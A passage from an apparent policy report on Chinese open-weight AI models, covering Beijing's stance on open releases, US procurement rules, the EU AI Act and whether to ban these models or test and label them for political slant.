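Those companies control the servers and can tell users apart, but a developer that publishes weights can't control who downloads them, so someone in Shanghai could get the international version. The developer would also have to explain to the authorities why it had published a model that discusses June 1989 frankly. It could reduce this risk by giving a foreign partner the base model and the non-political training data, and letting the partner train and publish the final model.

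#### Beijing's own debate about open weights

All of this assumes that the Chinese government will keep allowing open releases. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and "security and controllability," as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them, though some observers took Xi's call for encouraging open source as a firm commitment.

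The Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently found them acceptable. Webster lists several benefits for China, including more customers for its cloud companies and attention that helps startups attract investors and staff. Open release also suits companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end Beijing's tolerance of open-weight releases. The state already checks identities and monitors the platforms where people could organise, the best models need very expensive hardware, and the released weights contain some political controls. An official international version would lack those controls. But foreign developers have been publishing uncensored copies since early 2025 and Chinese open-weight releases have continued, so Beijing's tolerance may not depend on the controls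 in the weights.

Hacking ability seems more likely to change the policy. Shen (2026) quotes the researcher Mark Witzke, who thinks China may decide that models approaching the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that by September an American developer had reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, the maker of GLM, could build complete exploits about as well as an early version of Mythos. The committee adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

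If that happened, people could keep using the weights they had already downloaded. New models might be available only through the developers' own services, where outsiders couldn't fine-tune them, steer them or avoid the filters.

### What US agencies ask suppliers

The July 2025 executive order on AI in the federal government sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Training a model to present Beijing's position on Taiwan as fact would seem to violate both, although the order's title refers to "woke" AI and doesn't mention China.

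Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office. New contracts for language models must require compliance with the principles, and a supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Agencies must request four things from the supplier:

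- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card or similar summary of training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. These optional questions are far more relevant to Chinese models. They cover training done outside the United States, the content of system prompts and filters, bias test results, and changes made by anyone other than the original developer. One question covers changes made "to comply with any regulation" from another government, which would include changes made to follow China's content rules. According to the memo, some agencies will also need to compare performance in several languages.

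A supplier may not know how the original developer trained the model. A company that fine-tunes Qwen, for example, can describe its own training but cannot make Alibaba describe the post-training. The memo accepts that suppliers further from the original developer will have less information. It also exempts models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, so an agency that downloads Qwen has fewer obligations than one that buys a product containing it, though it should still check the model against the principles before use.

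Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. Self-evaluation matters a lot for slant because a supplier could choose a test that counts only refusals. The memo also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

#### A contract clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", which it defined as those "developed and produced in the United States".

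The June draft was looser. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models that American companies develop and run. They could still use incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if these created no security or foreign-control risk. The draft also required suppliers to follow the two principles, but did not require them to hand over weights or trade secrets.

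It divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own obligations. This is close to the division between original developers, hosts, modifiers and application builders. But a firm that fine-tunes a Chinese model and publishes the new weights could count as either a developer or an integrator, and the classification would determine what it has to document.

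Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the principles themselves, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA issued the final text on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text includes some of the changes industry groups had requested and took effect on 19 October.

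### Which Chinese models the US restricts

Congress has gone further for defence. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or related firms, and bars contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, security testing and critical missions. Another part of the law, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, prohibits DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's summary.

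Section 1532 directs the secretary to consider excluding models from other companies based in China or three other countries if they pose a security risk, so it doesn't automatically ban Qwen or Kimi. It also doesn't specify how to treat derivatives. For example, Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 from DeepSeek's weights, and lawyers could argue either way on whether DeepSeek "developed" it.

Several proposals would extend these limits. The No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced, would stop all federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party unless they get special approval (MeriTalk). A milder September bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House committees' November report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract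 work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also calls for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

Private companies remain free to use the models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that after Kimi K3 came out in July, officials discussed discouraging its use through procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings, without necessarily banning it. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October it had not added any over distillation. Zhipu is already on the list, but its weights are still public.

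### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including Chinese developers, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation but not from the other two duties. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

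A company that modifies a model takes on these duties only if the change is large. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 40,000 political questions uses far less than 1%, so a company wouldn't become responsible for a new model by doing what Perplexity did, or by using the same amount of training to add a slant.

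Cursor, by contrast, exceeded the threshold. If Kimi accounted for a quarter of the computing and Cursor for the rest, Cursor used three times as much as the original model, or nine times the threshold. It would then have its own duties for a version sold in Europe, limited to what it changed. Under the Commission's template for the training summary, developers must also name the model they started from, so Cursor would have had to name Kimi.

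The Act does little about political slant. It doesn't require general-purpose models to be accurate or neutral. Developers of systemic-risk models have to assess large-scale harms, which can include harm to democratic processes, and stricter rules apply to systems intended to influence votes. A chatbot that tells a student nobody died at Tiananmen probably falls under neither provision.

The training summary could help a little because it has to list the websites that supplied the most text, so readers could see whether Xinhua is among them. But the list would miss most of the state media wording, because it comes from other websites that copied it.

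### Ban the models, or test and label them?

The case for a ban rests largely on what happened with Huawei. The House committees argue that American carriers bought its network equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They think models could be even harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them. DoorDash's evidence partly supports this. The company said that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

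Supporters of a ban also worry about large-scale influence. A State Department spokesperson said the models are "designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to a CNBC story reproduced in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. Customers who never see a label can't correct for this, and ordinary tests may miss the slant in code or translations. A ban would protect them without requiring anyone to run a test.

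A model's nationality is only a rough guide to its answers. Nvidia's Nemotron sometimes repeats the Chinese government's line, but it would pass any test of origin because it is American. A well-modified Qwen might do better and still be illegal. CTGT's finance model, which was trained using DeepSeek, showed no measurable inherited slant. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former Apple privacy chief, told Albergotti that this result "calls into question whether it makes sense to ban these models".

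A ban would also leave companies with fewer good options. The House report acknowledges that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Some companies would switch to a closed American model and have to send their data to its developer. Chinese experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) make the related point that a ban would expose weaknesses in the American industry, though the article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, which has its own reasons to oppose a ban.

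Disclosure has the opposite problem, since buyers may read the label and use the model anyway. The title of a March ChinaFile article, *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), sums up the experience so far. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. But some buyers want the information. CTGT's founder told Albergotti that people in regulated industries are "stuck in paralysis" because they can't get Chinese-based models approved, and published test results would give them something to show their managers.

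A contract can let the buyer choose the test questions, test the product itself in each language, and cancel if the model fails and the supplier won't fix it. The test needs enough questions to reliably catch a model that exceeds the agreed limit. Suppose the contract allows slanted answers to 5% of political questions and the model's true rate is 10%. The model would pass a 20-question test that permits one slanted answer about 39% of the time, but would pass a 100-question test that permits five only about 6% of the time.

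For most products, this seems better than a ban because it also catches slanted American models and lets companies use corrected Chinese ones. A ban is easier to defend for military systems, where hidden flaws could do serious harm and the objections to Chinese models go well beyond how they answer political questions.

#### Do rules change what models say?

The effect of the American and European rules on models' answers is still largely unmeasured. Vought's memo doesn't require agencies or suppliers to publish test results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has made any model less slanted. A ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon changes which models people there use but doesn't alter DeepSeek's weights.

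Outside scrutiny has worked at least once. Perplexity fixed its compressed model after Rager and colleagues found that it was refusing requests. The company had a strong reason to act because it had already promised an uncensored model. A developer that had made no such promise might ignore the same finding.

Regulation can probably change models too, since China's rules are a likely cause of the refusals that Pan and Xu measured. But Chinese regulators can keep a service from opening, while an American agency can only decline to buy it. To find out whether declining to buy is enough to change models, researchers could put the same political questions to government suppliers' models from before and after the GSA clause took effect. They could then compare any change with the change in models from companies that don't sell to the government.
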